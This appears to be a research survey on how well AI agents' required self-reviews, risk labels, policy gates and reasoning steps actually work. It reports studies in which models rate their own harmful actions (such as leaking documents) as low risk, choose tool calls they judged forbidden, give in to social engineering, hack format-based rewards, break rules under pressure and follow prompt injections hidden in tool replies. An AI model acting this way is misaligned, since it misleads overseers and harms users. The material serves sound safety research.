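In Mohsin and colleagues' experiment, the agent could rewrite anything during the audits but usually rewrote nothing. Vestrum's final reviewer, which was also free to rewrite, changed two-thirds of the answers and made them worse overall. Allowing changes lets a review affect the work, but whether it helps depends on how well the reviewer identifies what needs changing.

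Tanveer's self-review shows how much an agent's success can depend on ignoring bad advice. The review rejected 18 correct answers. Gemini kept 15 of them and changed the other three, all of which became wrong. Because Gemini also repaired nine wrong answers, its success rate still appeared to rise slightly. If a scaffold had forced it to act on every rejection, and all 18 correct answers had become wrong, its success rate would have fallen to 43% even with the nine repairs, nine points below the rate with no review.

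## Experiments on risk labels and safety checks

A risk label can prevent harm only if the agent knows that a kind of action is dangerous, recognizes the danger in the current case, and writes the right label. The label also has to change what happens next. The shop agent might know that deleting customer records is risky but still label its own merge "low", or it might label the merge "high" and go ahead anyway.

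### Knowing about a risk and avoiding it

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested models on the same dangerous situations in three ways. They started from ToolEmu, a set of 144 agent tasks in which a language model simulates the tools' replies. Agents working on these tasks produced 934 trajectories, from which the researchers selected 328 that contained a risky action. They turned each one into three tests:

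- Knowledge: the model reads a general description, such as an agent deleting files from a full disk without checking whether they matter, and says whether the action is risky.
- Identification: the model reads the actual trajectory and answers the same question.
- Execution: the model takes over as the agent just before the risky action. Another language model scores the safety of what it does next from 0 to 3, and only a 3 is a pass.

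The table gives pass rates for seven of the models. The last two columns show the results of repeating the execution test with safety guidelines in the prompt, and with a separate verifier.

| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution | With safety prompt | With verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5% | 77.1% | 25.6% | 50.0% | 72.6% |
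| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% | 49.1% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 82.0% | 8.5% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

The nine models' average pass rate was 99% on knowledge, 78% on identification and 13% on execution. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so these rates may no longer be current.

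The design also makes the gap look larger than it would be in ordinary work, because the researchers chose situations in which agents had already acted riskily. Every case was risky, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would get full marks on the first two tests. The high scores show that models will call a risky action risky, but a useful label must also be "low" when the action is safe.

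In the execution test, the agent received only the task and did not have to write a label. When Tang and colleagues added safety guidelines to the prompt, the average pass rate rose from 14% to 45% across the eight models they tested this way. Much of the gap therefore arises because agents do not apply what they know until the prompt mentions safety.

The verifier, a second copy of the agent's model, checked each proposed action before the agent carried it out. If it found a risk, it returned a criticism so that the agent could propose a different action. Models recognized risks better in general descriptions, so the scaffold first had the model summarize the trajectory in general terms. In one case about sharing financial data, the verifier focused on the date range when it had no summary, but with the summary it flagged that the agent was about to send sensitive information without the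 user's consent.

The verifier raised the average pass rate to 69%, and a single round of criticism produced most of the gain. Helpfulness scores stayed about the same for most models. The tests did not include a placebo verifier that only told the agent to reconsider, so some of the improvement may come from having a second try. They also do not show how often the verifier would reject safe actions.

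### Rating an action as one's own

Tang and colleagues' verifier judged actions in a separate call to the model. In OpenHands, by contrast, the agent can write the risk label in the same message as the command. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether this makes models more lenient. They asked for ratings of the same kinds of action in three arrangements:

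- Baseline: in a new conversation, the user shows the model an action and asks for a rating.
- Previous turn: the action appears in the model's own earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating.
- Same turn: the model produces the action and the rating in one response.

The experiments tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on tasks that included writing code, handling email and responding to system notifications. Most ratings were on a scale from 0 to 10.

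The projects' tests determined which code patches were correct. Khullar and colleagues used the AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated correct patches from incorrect ones. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. It was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn arrangement and 0.89 in the same-turn one. Most of the drop came from incorrect patches getting higher ratings.

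Models also tended to rate an action as less risky when it appeared to be their own. In one experiment, comments planted in the code led models to write insecure patches. Models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as their own work. In simulated email tasks, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

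Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect. Its average ratings typically stayed within half a point whether the prompt attributed the patch to it, to another model or to nobody. In the coding tasks, the bias mostly disappeared when the earlier message contained another model's patch. So the follow-up question alone does not explain the leniency, and the model seems to respond in some way to having produced the patch. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

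This bias could push an agent's risk labels toward "low", most strongly for its own mistakes. Under OpenHands' default policy, changing a label from high to medium would be enough to let a command run without a pause. The size of the effect in practice is uncertain, because Khullar and colleagues used numerical ratings and short conversations instead of three-level labels in long runs.

Testing labels on a fixed collection of commands would probably miss the problem. When models rated code they had not written, the AUROC was 0.99 even when the code was presented as their own. That result may help explain why Song found little benefit from reviewing in a fresh conversation, since the reviewing model had not made the planted errors itself.

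### When the verdict and the action disagree

An agent may correctly label a tool call as forbidden and still choose it. *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 60 scenarios, each with a stated policy, a set of tools and a forbidden call that would have worked. In one version of each scenario, the model judged whether a proposed call should be allowed or blocked. In the other, it chose its next call from several options. Qwen3-32B correctly judged that the forbidden call should be blocked but still chose it in 16 scenarios, Mistral Small 3.2 did so in 35, and Gemma 3 27B did so in all 60.

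The model gave its verdict and chose its action in separate prompts, so it could not read the verdict when choosing. Chen, Zhao and colleagues also put the verdict and the choice in one text and altered the model's internal activity just before the verdict. The alteration pushed the verdict strongly toward "block" but affected the later choice no more reliably than a random alteration did. But adding a "block" cue to the prompt strongly shifted all three models away from the forbidden call.

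The words of a verdict can therefore influence the next action even when the internal state that produced them does not, which is a reason to have the agent write the label before the command. However, the experiment measured the probability the model assigned to each call, not an agent's behavior over a whole task.

In *When Saying "No" Is Not Enough*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) observed that some agents wrote refusals that matched the policy while proposing the unsafe tool call in the same response. Blocking the calls did not always stop the agents from proposing them. When such a run causes no harm, the external block may be the only reason, so an operator who removed it because nothing had gone wrong would be taking a considerable risk.

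*Mind the GAP* (2026) found the same combination in all six models it tested, across 17,420 data points in fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu (2026) ran two models through 1,500 simulated financial scenarios. Under the same rules, the models committed no violations when they could only write text, but violation rates reached up to 85% when they had tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that models with tools failed to act safely on up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. To know whether an agent refused, an operator needs to check its tool calls as well as its message.

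### Training an agent to use its safety check

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a written safety check can work. Its agents plan, may then write a safety check, and then either make a tool call or use a special tool that refuses and ends the task. During training, another language model compared pairs of trajectories and rewarded the safer and more appropriate one.

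The researchers also trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had the refusal tool but no separate safety check. On AgentHarm, a test with harmful tasks and matching harmless ones, this version refused 59% of the harmful tasks, while the version with the check refused 87%. Six repeat runs of the full training gave refusal rates from 75% to 94%, so variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the difference.

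The check clearly made the agent more willing to refuse, but it is less clear that it reduced harm. The harm score was 0.09 with the check and 0.12 without it, but the six repeat runs ranged from 0.03 to 0.15. Without the check, the agent refused fewer harmless tasks (7% against 15%) and fell for fewer attacks hidden in tool replies (24% against 33%).

Not every model needed to write a separate safety check. After the same training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote one on only 0.1% of its turns but refused 89% of harmful tasks, because it reasoned about safety in its ordinary thinking. Someone judging this agent by a log of completed checks would wrongly conclude that it neglected safety.

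GPT-4o and GPT-5 received the instructions and the refusal tool without any training. Their refusals rose from zero to more than 90% on harmful tasks, and from zero to 19% and 24% on harmless ones. The models received both additions at once, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the safety check. The refusal tool may account for much of the increase, because it gave the models a way to act on their judgement.

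More reasoning can also make agents less safe. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) studied agents that could not reach their goal within the rules. The agents sometimes broke the rules to reach it, and models with stronger reasoning did so sooner and wrote justifications for the violation.

### A completeness check that passed everything

Some gates check only the form of what the agent writes. They may require an answer in every field or a comment on every piece of evidence. These checks take little compute and give the same result every time, but they are useful only if good and bad decisions differ in form.

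*Evaluation Theater* used eight language models in simulated security work to test a gate that checked whether a model's structured answer addressed all the evidence. In 193 trials, a model changed its verdict. It had good reason to in 144, and in the other 49 it gave in to social engineering, meaning messages designed to manipulate it. All 193 answers got a perfect completeness score, and the gate never blocked anything.

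The study's mirror-pair diagnostic compares the gate's pass rates on two kinds of case that can look the same in form but should get opposite decisions, here justified and unjustified changes of verdict. The gate passed 100% of both, so the difference between the rates was zero. The overall pass rate alone can't reveal this problem, because a gate that passes everything would look ideal if every change were justified.

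*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about language models that grade other models' work. A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit is irrelevant to what it is supposed to measure, and change its verdict when even a small edit alters that. The researchers prove that these two properties are independent, so a judge needs a separate score for each. For example, a gate that always passes fully meets the first requirement but never meets the second.

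The 49 unjustified changes are a fairly small sample, and a gate that blocks 6% of such changes on average would have about a one-in-twenty chance of blocking none of them. In this simulation, though, passing the gate did not help distinguish justified changes from unjustified ones.

In some trials, the model wrote in its structured answer that it was suspicious and then changed its verdict anyway. *Evaluation Theater* calls this "recognize-but-capitulate". The warning was visible in the answer, but the gate checked only that the answer was complete.

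Asking the model how sure it is may not help. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) examined language models that judge other models' answers. The judges' verdicts were highly stable when the researchers repeated the question, but could reverse when someone challenged them. Neither their stated confidence nor their revised justifications showed which verdicts were vulnerable to a challenge.

*Evaluation Theater* instead proposes the Cognitive Compliance Index, a score based on the content of the answer. Its AUROC was 0.934 (95% interval 0.899 to 0.966), which means it correctly ranked about 6,590 of the 7,056 possible pairs of a justified and an unjustified change (144 × 49).

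That is strong separation, but the AUROC does not determine where to set the blocking threshold. A stricter threshold stops more unjustified changes but also more justified ones. The result comes from one simulation, and the index could become less accurate if people trying to manipulate the model learn which signals the index uses.

### Gates that check facts instead of the agent's account

A gate can check information that the agent did not write instead of relying on the agent's own account. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents a system that turns a company's written policy into rules for tool calls. A language model drafts the rules once, ordinary software checks them for defects, and a program then applies them to every call. The program uses only the tools' replies and the user's messages, so it ignores an agent's claim that the user has agreed. When it blocks a call, it reports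 which rule applied, and the agent can try something else.

The experiments tested the system on simulated customer service for an airline (50 tasks, five runs each) and a retailer (114 tasks, four runs each). The agent was the open-weight model gemma-4-26B. A run counts as a "safe completion" only if the agent completed the task without breaking any policy rule covered by a separate, hand-written checker.

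| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Safe completion | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |
| Safe completion if one "yes" can cover several changes | 35.6% | 47.6% | 47.1% | 47.8% |
| Changes to company data per run | 1.41 | 0.46 | 1.34 | 1.28 |
| Share of those changes that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |

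The gain in safe completion was 15.2 points for the airline (95% interval 7.2 to 24.0) and 6.8 points for the retailer (2.0 to 11.8). The policy requires the customer to say "yes" before a change. If this is read as letting a single "yes" cover several announced changes, the retail gain shrinks to 0.7 points (−4.6 to 5.9), while the airline gain remains clear.

Much of the airline gain came from stopping the agent from making changes. With the gate it made about a third as many changes, and most of the changes it made without the gate had broken a rule. The pattern is clearer with a second agent, Llama-3.3-70B. Its safe completion rose from 18.4% to 46.8% (117 of 250 runs), yet it made only 28 changes, so at least 89 runs succeeded without one. In many of these tasks the right outcome is evidently to leave the booking unchanged, and a gate would probably help less where most requests are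 legitimate.

The gate can also block legitimate work. One customer agreed to a booking, but the first attempt failed because of a formatting error. The gate treated the retry as a new change that needed a new "yes". The agent apologized and transferred the customer to a human instead of asking again.

### Rules that never work

A written rule can itself be ineffective. When Yu, Kim and Choi compiled the policies without their defect checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function. One retail rule required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, including the two tools for identifying customers. An operator would notice that immediately because the agent could not use any tool.

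A rule that never blocks anything is harder to notice. The researchers also tested the system on AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in material that the agent reads. In the tasks for the messaging service Slack, one rule checked a field named `recipient`, but most of the tools it covered had no such field. The rule could therefore never block a call to those tools, and 15 of 105 attacks succeeded through them.

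Repairing the rule stopped all 15, but success on harmless tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3% (it was 90.5% without a gate). The repaired rule let the agent use only channels, people and links that the user had named. Ordinary Slack work often involves links or channels that the agent finds by reading messages, and the rule could not distinguish these from an attacker's.

### What a policy gate cannot check

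For the shop agent, a gate of this kind could check the database for open orders and block a deletion, regardless of the agent's risk label. It could determine whether two similar records belong to the same customer only if the database contained a fact that settled it.

The gate in *NOMOS* also does not check what the agent writes to the user. One AgentDojo attack only tries to make the agent recommend a particular hotel, which requires no tool call. The gate does not enforce parts of the policy that the compiler missed, either. Of the 40 retail violations that remained, 21 broke two rules missing from the compiled set.

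Even an existing rule may only approximate the policy. The airline's policy forbids modifying basic economy flights, but the compiled rule also blocked cabin upgrades that the policy allows. In the banking tasks, the gate treated a payment as requested if the user had named the recipient or the recipient appeared in past transactions. It blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 runs the agent sent money to a familiar recipient because of the attacker's instructions.

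The gate also treats the structured data that tools return as reliable, so an attacker who could get a small incoming payment into the transaction history might count as a familiar recipient. The experiments did not test this because the AgentDojo attacks could not create such records.

A language model that reads the whole conversation could in principle catch some of these cases. Yu, Kim and Choi tried one as the gate on the airline tasks. Task success did not differ significantly from that under the compiled rules, but the runs took 74% longer. When a smaller local model checked the actions, the agent succeeded in all five runs on only 16% of the tasks, compared with 32% under the compiled rules.

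## Studies of reasoning steps and the model's internal state

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, the chain-of-thought, often contains plans, checks and second thoughts that resemble the steps operators require of agents. Researchers can test each step because the model produces its answer from the question and the text so far. They can cut the text off after any sentence and ask for an answer, or change a number and see whether the answer changes. If the model's weights are public, they can also examine its activations, the internal values it computes as it reads and writes each token.

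Most of these studies use mathematics problems or quiz questions, which give the model no files to inspect, tests to run or gates to pass. The models also reflected without being required to. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about required agent steps.

### How often reflection changes the answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. A separate language model read each solution and marked every line that gave a candidate answer, which required it to recognize the quantity the question asked for but not to solve the problem. People checked 426 of these marks and judged 94% correct.

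Kang and colleagues counted the text between one candidate answer and the next as a reflection, and a program compared both answers with the correct one. A reflection was confirmatory if the answer stayed the same, whether right or wrong, and corrective if a wrong answer became right. Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models under 2% were corrective. The text after the first candidate answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

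The 2% figure understates how useful reflection was, because one solution can contain many reflections and a right answer leaves nothing to correct. The share of errors removed is a better measure. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, it used 30% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. The error rate rose from 15.3% to 19.1%, so the later text had been removing about one error in five. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from the small model that detected candidate answers, which could have stopped the reasoning too early.

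Checks on intermediate results follow the same pattern. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 label the steps in solutions by four models. They found that 85% to 95% of rechecks only confirmed what the model had already written. Both studies also found more reflection on easier problems, where there is less to correct.

Many of these rechecks can be removed with little loss of accuracy. Long and colleagues built a system that looks up similar past rechecks and prompts the model to move on if those rarely found an error. It cut token use by up to 20.3% and kept accuracy about the same. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) blocked the word "wait" whenever the model gave it a low probability. This shortened the output of five models by 8% to 19%, with nearly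 the same accuracy. Both methods leave some rechecks in place, so they do not show that a model could do without checking altogether.

### Reflection on wrong answers

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined the double-checks that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ write after reaching an answer to a mathematics problem. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers this way, all by changing the format of the answer rather than the mathematics. QwQ corrected none and turned three right answers into wrong ones.

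The researchers then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut off the text right after that answer and prompted the model to analyze why its attempt had succeeded or failed, consider where other choices would have led, and adjust its strategy. The prompt included examples of such reflection. The model then reached the right answer in 43 cases (69%).

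This suggests that a more specific review can correct answers that a routine double-check leaves wrong. However, the experiment had no comparison group that retried from the same point. It also included only wrong answers, 62 in all, so it did not measure how often the same prompt would turn a right answer into a wrong one. A request to analyze causes may also hint that something went wrong, and an operator who does not know which answers are wrong could not limit that hint to those answers.

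Chen and colleagues repeated their wider analysis on a newer model, MiniMax-M2. Self-checking was more common in its correct solutions than in its wrong ones, a pattern the older models did not show. This is only a correlation. The newer model still rarely looked for the cause of an error.

In two other studies, reflection was a required step. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to supply trick questions suitable for a psychological test. Each question needed a single right answer and a tempting wrong one, and could not copy a published item from the test. The models had to invent the questions in half of the sessions and find existing ones in the other half. Three language models graded the results. When a question failed, the model that supplied it had to explain the failure, write advice for itself and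 try again.

The average share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. Roughly a quarter of the retries succeeded. Of those that failed again, 85% failed for the same category of reason as before, such as copying a known question. Random draws from the same mix of failures would have matched 75% of the time, so the models repeated their mistakes somewhat more often than chance.

The experiment also included a plain retry, in which the model replaced the failed questions without any written advice. This did about as well as two of the three kinds of advice. The third kind, a written explanation of the failure, did better on average, but the advantage was not significant in six of the eight models. Advice also did little to prevent repeated mistakes. When a plain retry failed, it repeated the original failure 89% of the time, compared with 84% to 85% for failed retries with advice. Most of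 the improvement therefore seems to come from a second attempt at the questions the graders had rejected.

*ReFlect* (2026) gives the clearest example of a required reflection with almost no effect. In a pilot with 60 problems per model, the prompt required a Qwen model and a Llama model to write reflection blocks with fixed headings for consistency, assumptions and direction. A typical block found no contradictions or unsupported assumptions and ended with the decision to continue. Of 100 blocks, 90 were boilerplate. Reflection changed the course of only one run, in which the Qwen model replaced one wrong answer with another. It lengthened the output by 30% to 60%.

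The Llama result is partly a case of skipped steps, because 85% of its runs contained no proper reflection block. The sample is also small. Qwen had one change in 60 runs, so its true rate could be as high as 8.9%.

### The True-Thinking Score

Counts of changed answers cover only the text after a first answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, developed the True-Thinking Score (TTS), which can measure the influence of any step in the reasoning. The calculation for a step s works as follows:

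1. Stop the reasoning just after s, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability of y*, the answer that the model gives after its full reasoning.
2. Make small changes to the numbers in s and record the probability of y* again. The difference measures necessity, or how much the answer depends on s when all the earlier steps are intact.
3. Change the numbers in all the earlier steps, then repeat both measurements. The difference now measures sufficiency, or how far s can lead the model to y* when the earlier steps are unreliable.
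4. Average the two differences, ignoring their signs.

With C for the earlier steps and a prime (′) for a changed version, the formula is

TTS(s) = ½ · ( |P(y* | C, s) − P(y* | C, s′)| + |P(y* | C′, s) − P(y* | C′, s′)| )

Suppose a model has to work out the price of three boxes at $4 each plus $5 for delivery. It writes "3 × 4 = 12", then "12 + 5 = 17", then "Check: 17 − 5 = 12, and 12 = 3 × 4." The probabilities of the answer 17 might be as follows (the numbers are invented):

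| Step | All intact | Step changed | Earlier steps changed | Both changed | TTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 5 = 17 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.10 | ½ · (0.60 + 0.80) = 0.70 |
| The check | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.20 | ½ · (0 + 0) = 0 |

The addition strongly affects the answer. The correct check could have exposed the false numbers in the earlier steps, but the model gives the same answers whether the check is right or wrong.

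Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less. On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super. All three models are from 2026, so the pattern is not limited to older models. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks.

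Few steps had a large influence on the answer. The most detailed figures come from an older and smaller model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. On competition problems, 6.4% of its steps scored above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7. High-scoring and low-scoring steps alternated within the same solution, so a reader could not find all the influential steps in one place.

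Deleting steps is one way to check the score. Nemotron3-Super kept most of its accuracy after the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring ones. The score therefore identifies many steps that the model can do without.

The test can also miss a step's influence because the model must answer immediately after the step, which cuts off what it would have written next. A sentence such as "Wait, try another method" contains no numbers to change and does not lead directly to an answer, yet it may start the line of reasoning that finds one. Plans often work indirectly like this. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is approximate and suited mainly to mathematics. The edits also insert text that the model did not write, and *Thought Branches* found that this can understate a step's importance.

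Another experiment tested whether steering could make a model use a correct self-check that had not affected its answer. To steer the model, the researchers calculated the average difference in activations between high-scoring and low-scoring steps and added it to the activations at a chosen step. In the test cases, the self-check contained the information needed to fix the error, but the model had followed the wrong numbers in earlier steps. Steering at the self-check produced the right answer in up to about 51% of these cases.

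### When the answer appears inside the model

A step may have no effect because the model can already answer without it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used three methods to estimate how early the final answer is available:

- A probe is a small classifier that predicts the model's final answer from its activations up to a given point.
- A forced answer comes from stopping the reasoning at that point and having the model choose an option immediately.
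- A text monitor is another language model that reads the same partial reasoning and reports which answer it has settled on, if any.

If the first two methods identify the answer long before the monitor can, the model could have answered well before its written reasoning revealed the answer. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative". They measured it as the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on. A value near zero means the two rose together.

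| Model | MMLU-Redux (mostly recall) | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was largely performative on easy questions, but on hard ones its internal answer developed along with the text. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS. On one easy question, about the term "New World Order", the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer more than 90% confidence before the reasoning began. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change.

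An answer that a probe can read early may be a guess that later reasoning could overturn, so Boppana and colleagues tested stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident enough. On easy questions, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of DeepSeek-R1's tokens and kept 97% of its accuracy. On hard questions, stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy.

Boppana and colleagues also examined visible changes of mind, such as backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations. They conclude that these track real shifts in the model's "belief", meaning the answer that the probe reads from the activations. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 at first favored the correct answer for Python 2. When it identified the question as being about Python 3, its text and the probe's reading changed together.

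The overall evidence for this is more modest. On the easy questions, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 2.0 changes of mind per 100 steps in responses where the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout, and 4.5 per 100 in its other responses. That ratio of about two to one does not support the abstract's claim that such passages occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. The timing was also inconsistent. DeepSeek-R1 tended to write a change of mind after the probe shifted on easy questions but not on hard ones, while GPT-OSS tended to write one before the probe shifted. A phrase such as "wait, that's wrong" is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty somewhere in the response, but it does not reliably mark the moment when the answer changed.

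In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar lag in nine models, including Qwen3.5-9B. At each step, they estimated the probability of the correct answer from the model's internal layers and checked whether the text had already stated that answer. The internal probability and the text agreed on 62% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches, the internal probability had stopped changing while the deliberation in the text continued. Replacing the text of these steps left accuracy essentially the same (p = 0.78).

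Agreement ranged from 4% to 92% across combinations of model and task, and the type of task mattered more than the model. Li and colleagues tracked only the correct answer, so their measure would miss cases where a model settles early on a wrong one, which are the cases where a review could help most.

### Deciding on a tool call before reasoning about it

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) is the study of a model's internal state that is closest to agent work. It used probes trained on Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B to predict, before the model had written any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. On two sets of tool-use questions, the probes' AUROC was above 0.90 for both models. The early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

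Steering toward or away from a tool call changed the decision in 11% to 79% of cases at the strongest setting, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether the steering was toward or away from the call. Steering with an unrelated direction of similar strength changed no decisions. The reasoning often justified the new decision. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not play music. When steered toward a tool call, it produced reasoning that led to setting the volume to 100.

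The written reasoning may still have been useful despite these results. The prompt often determines the right choice, so a probe may detect that no tool fits the request even if the model needs its reasoning to act on that fact. Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered the model both before and throughout its reasoning, so the changed decisions do not prove that the initial state had already determined the choice. The example shows that a model can write a fluent justification for a bad tool call. An operator who requires a reason before each call should not treat a plausible one as evidence that the agent weighed the alternatives.

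### Why good and bad revisions rise together

If reviews fix some answers and spoil others, developers might try to build a scaffold that keeps the good revisions and blocks the bad ones. Hu's *One Axis, No Brake* explains that this is difficult because a revision can only spoil an answer that was right and only fix one that was wrong. The scaffold would therefore have to determine whether the original answer was right, which is what the review was meant to do.

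In Hu's experiments, a model answered a multiple-choice question, saw a summary in which other models disagreed with it, and then answered again. The summary gave no arguments or evidence. Signals such as the model's stated confidence and its activations could partly distinguish right original answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.89 across six model families. A filter based on confidence blocked about 95% of the harmful revisions, but it also blocked most of the helpful ones. A classifier trained on the model's written reasons for revising did no better than chance.

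Hu also steered the models' activations along the direction that best distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This changed how often the models revised their answers, but helpful and harmful revisions increased or decreased together. Within the range of practical interest, the changes in the two rates differed by less than 5 percentage points in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

The models made their revisions after others disagreed with them, so the experiment did not test self-review directly, and most of the models were small and fairly old. The argument applies more widely, though. A prompt that only makes an agent more willing to change its work gives it no new way to tell good work from bad. Running a test or looking up a record can help it tell the difference, because this adds information the agent did not have. In Hu's experiments, changing the information shown before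 the revision did help, as unanimous wrong panels caused about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as mixed ones.

### Does training reward empty reviews?

Models may write checks that have no effect because they learned from examples full of them. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on correct solutions, which they cut off after the first candidate answer in one training set, after the second in another, and so on up to the sixth. Each set contained the same total amount of text. Models trained on the longest solutions were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and the reflections that followed for only 0.3.

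The training therefore helped without teaching the models to correct themselves. Including more examples in which a reflection fixed an error did not make them better at fixing errors. Kang and colleagues suggest that solutions with more reflection expose a model to more ways of solving a problem. The models also learned the habit of rechecking, and wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens of reflection per solution for that 0.3-point gain.

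Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results, showed the same pattern. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after such training. First answers improved by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the contribution of reflection grew by 0.3 and 0.1. A reward for the final answer gives the model no credit for a check that changes nothing, but it also gives no reason to skip the check unless extra length is penalized.

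Rewarding the form of a review directly would be riskier. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model answering questions about charts was rewarded only for using the right format. Its reward rose 4.7-fold, but its accuracy only 1.1-fold. When the reward also depended on the answer, each unit of reward brought more than four times as much accuracy. Grading individual steps can also fail. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) describes two such methods under which rewards climbed quickly while the text became repetitive and accuracy fell. A method that tied each step's reward to the final outcome avoided this.

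Some newer training methods try to reward only useful reflection. *R2-Write* (2026), a method for training models to write, gives credit for reflection only when the final text also scores well. This prevents a model from earning credit for a tidy review of bad work, but a review with no content can still earn it if the text is good. *OPERA* (2026) comes closer to rewarding reflection for its effect. It gives credit for a reflection only if it makes a reference answer more probable, and it gives less credit for each further reflection. But it ignores the size of the increase, so a reflection that barely changes the probability counts as much as one that fixes a serious error.

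These experiments make it plausible that rewarding agents for completing reviews would produce emptier reviews, but none tested this on an agent with a required review. The safety training by Agarwal and colleagues is closer to real agent work, but it rewarded whole trajectories, so it does not show the effect of rewarding completed checks.

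## Records of agents at work

Most operators never run experiments on their agents' required steps, but they do keep logs. A log shows how often an agent performed a step, what it concluded and what it did next, but not what it would have done without the step. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), for example, Claude Code and Codex ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 pieces of work with readable tool calls. Because the agents never skipped the tests, these records don't allow even a flawed comparison between runs with and without them.

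Logs become more useful when someone adds a fact the agent did not have, such as whether its solution was correct when the agent checked it.

### Ten agents checking their own solutions

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that fact for ten models working at a command line. Each model attempted the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1 three times in Terminus-2, a simple scaffold. The scaffold's prompt does not tell the model to check its finished work, so the models' checks were voluntary.

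The method works as follows:

1. Three language models read each trajectory and mark the first point at which the agent has a complete solution that it could submit, whether right or wrong.
2. They classify the first round of checks after that point. The checks may expose an error, find none or give no usable result. Only outside evidence counts, such as running the program or opening a file. A remark that the work looks correct does not.
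3. The researchers start a fresh copy of the environment, repeat the recorded commands up to the marked point, and run the benchmark's official tests on the result.
4. They compare the official result with the agent's own verdict and with the result at the end of the run.

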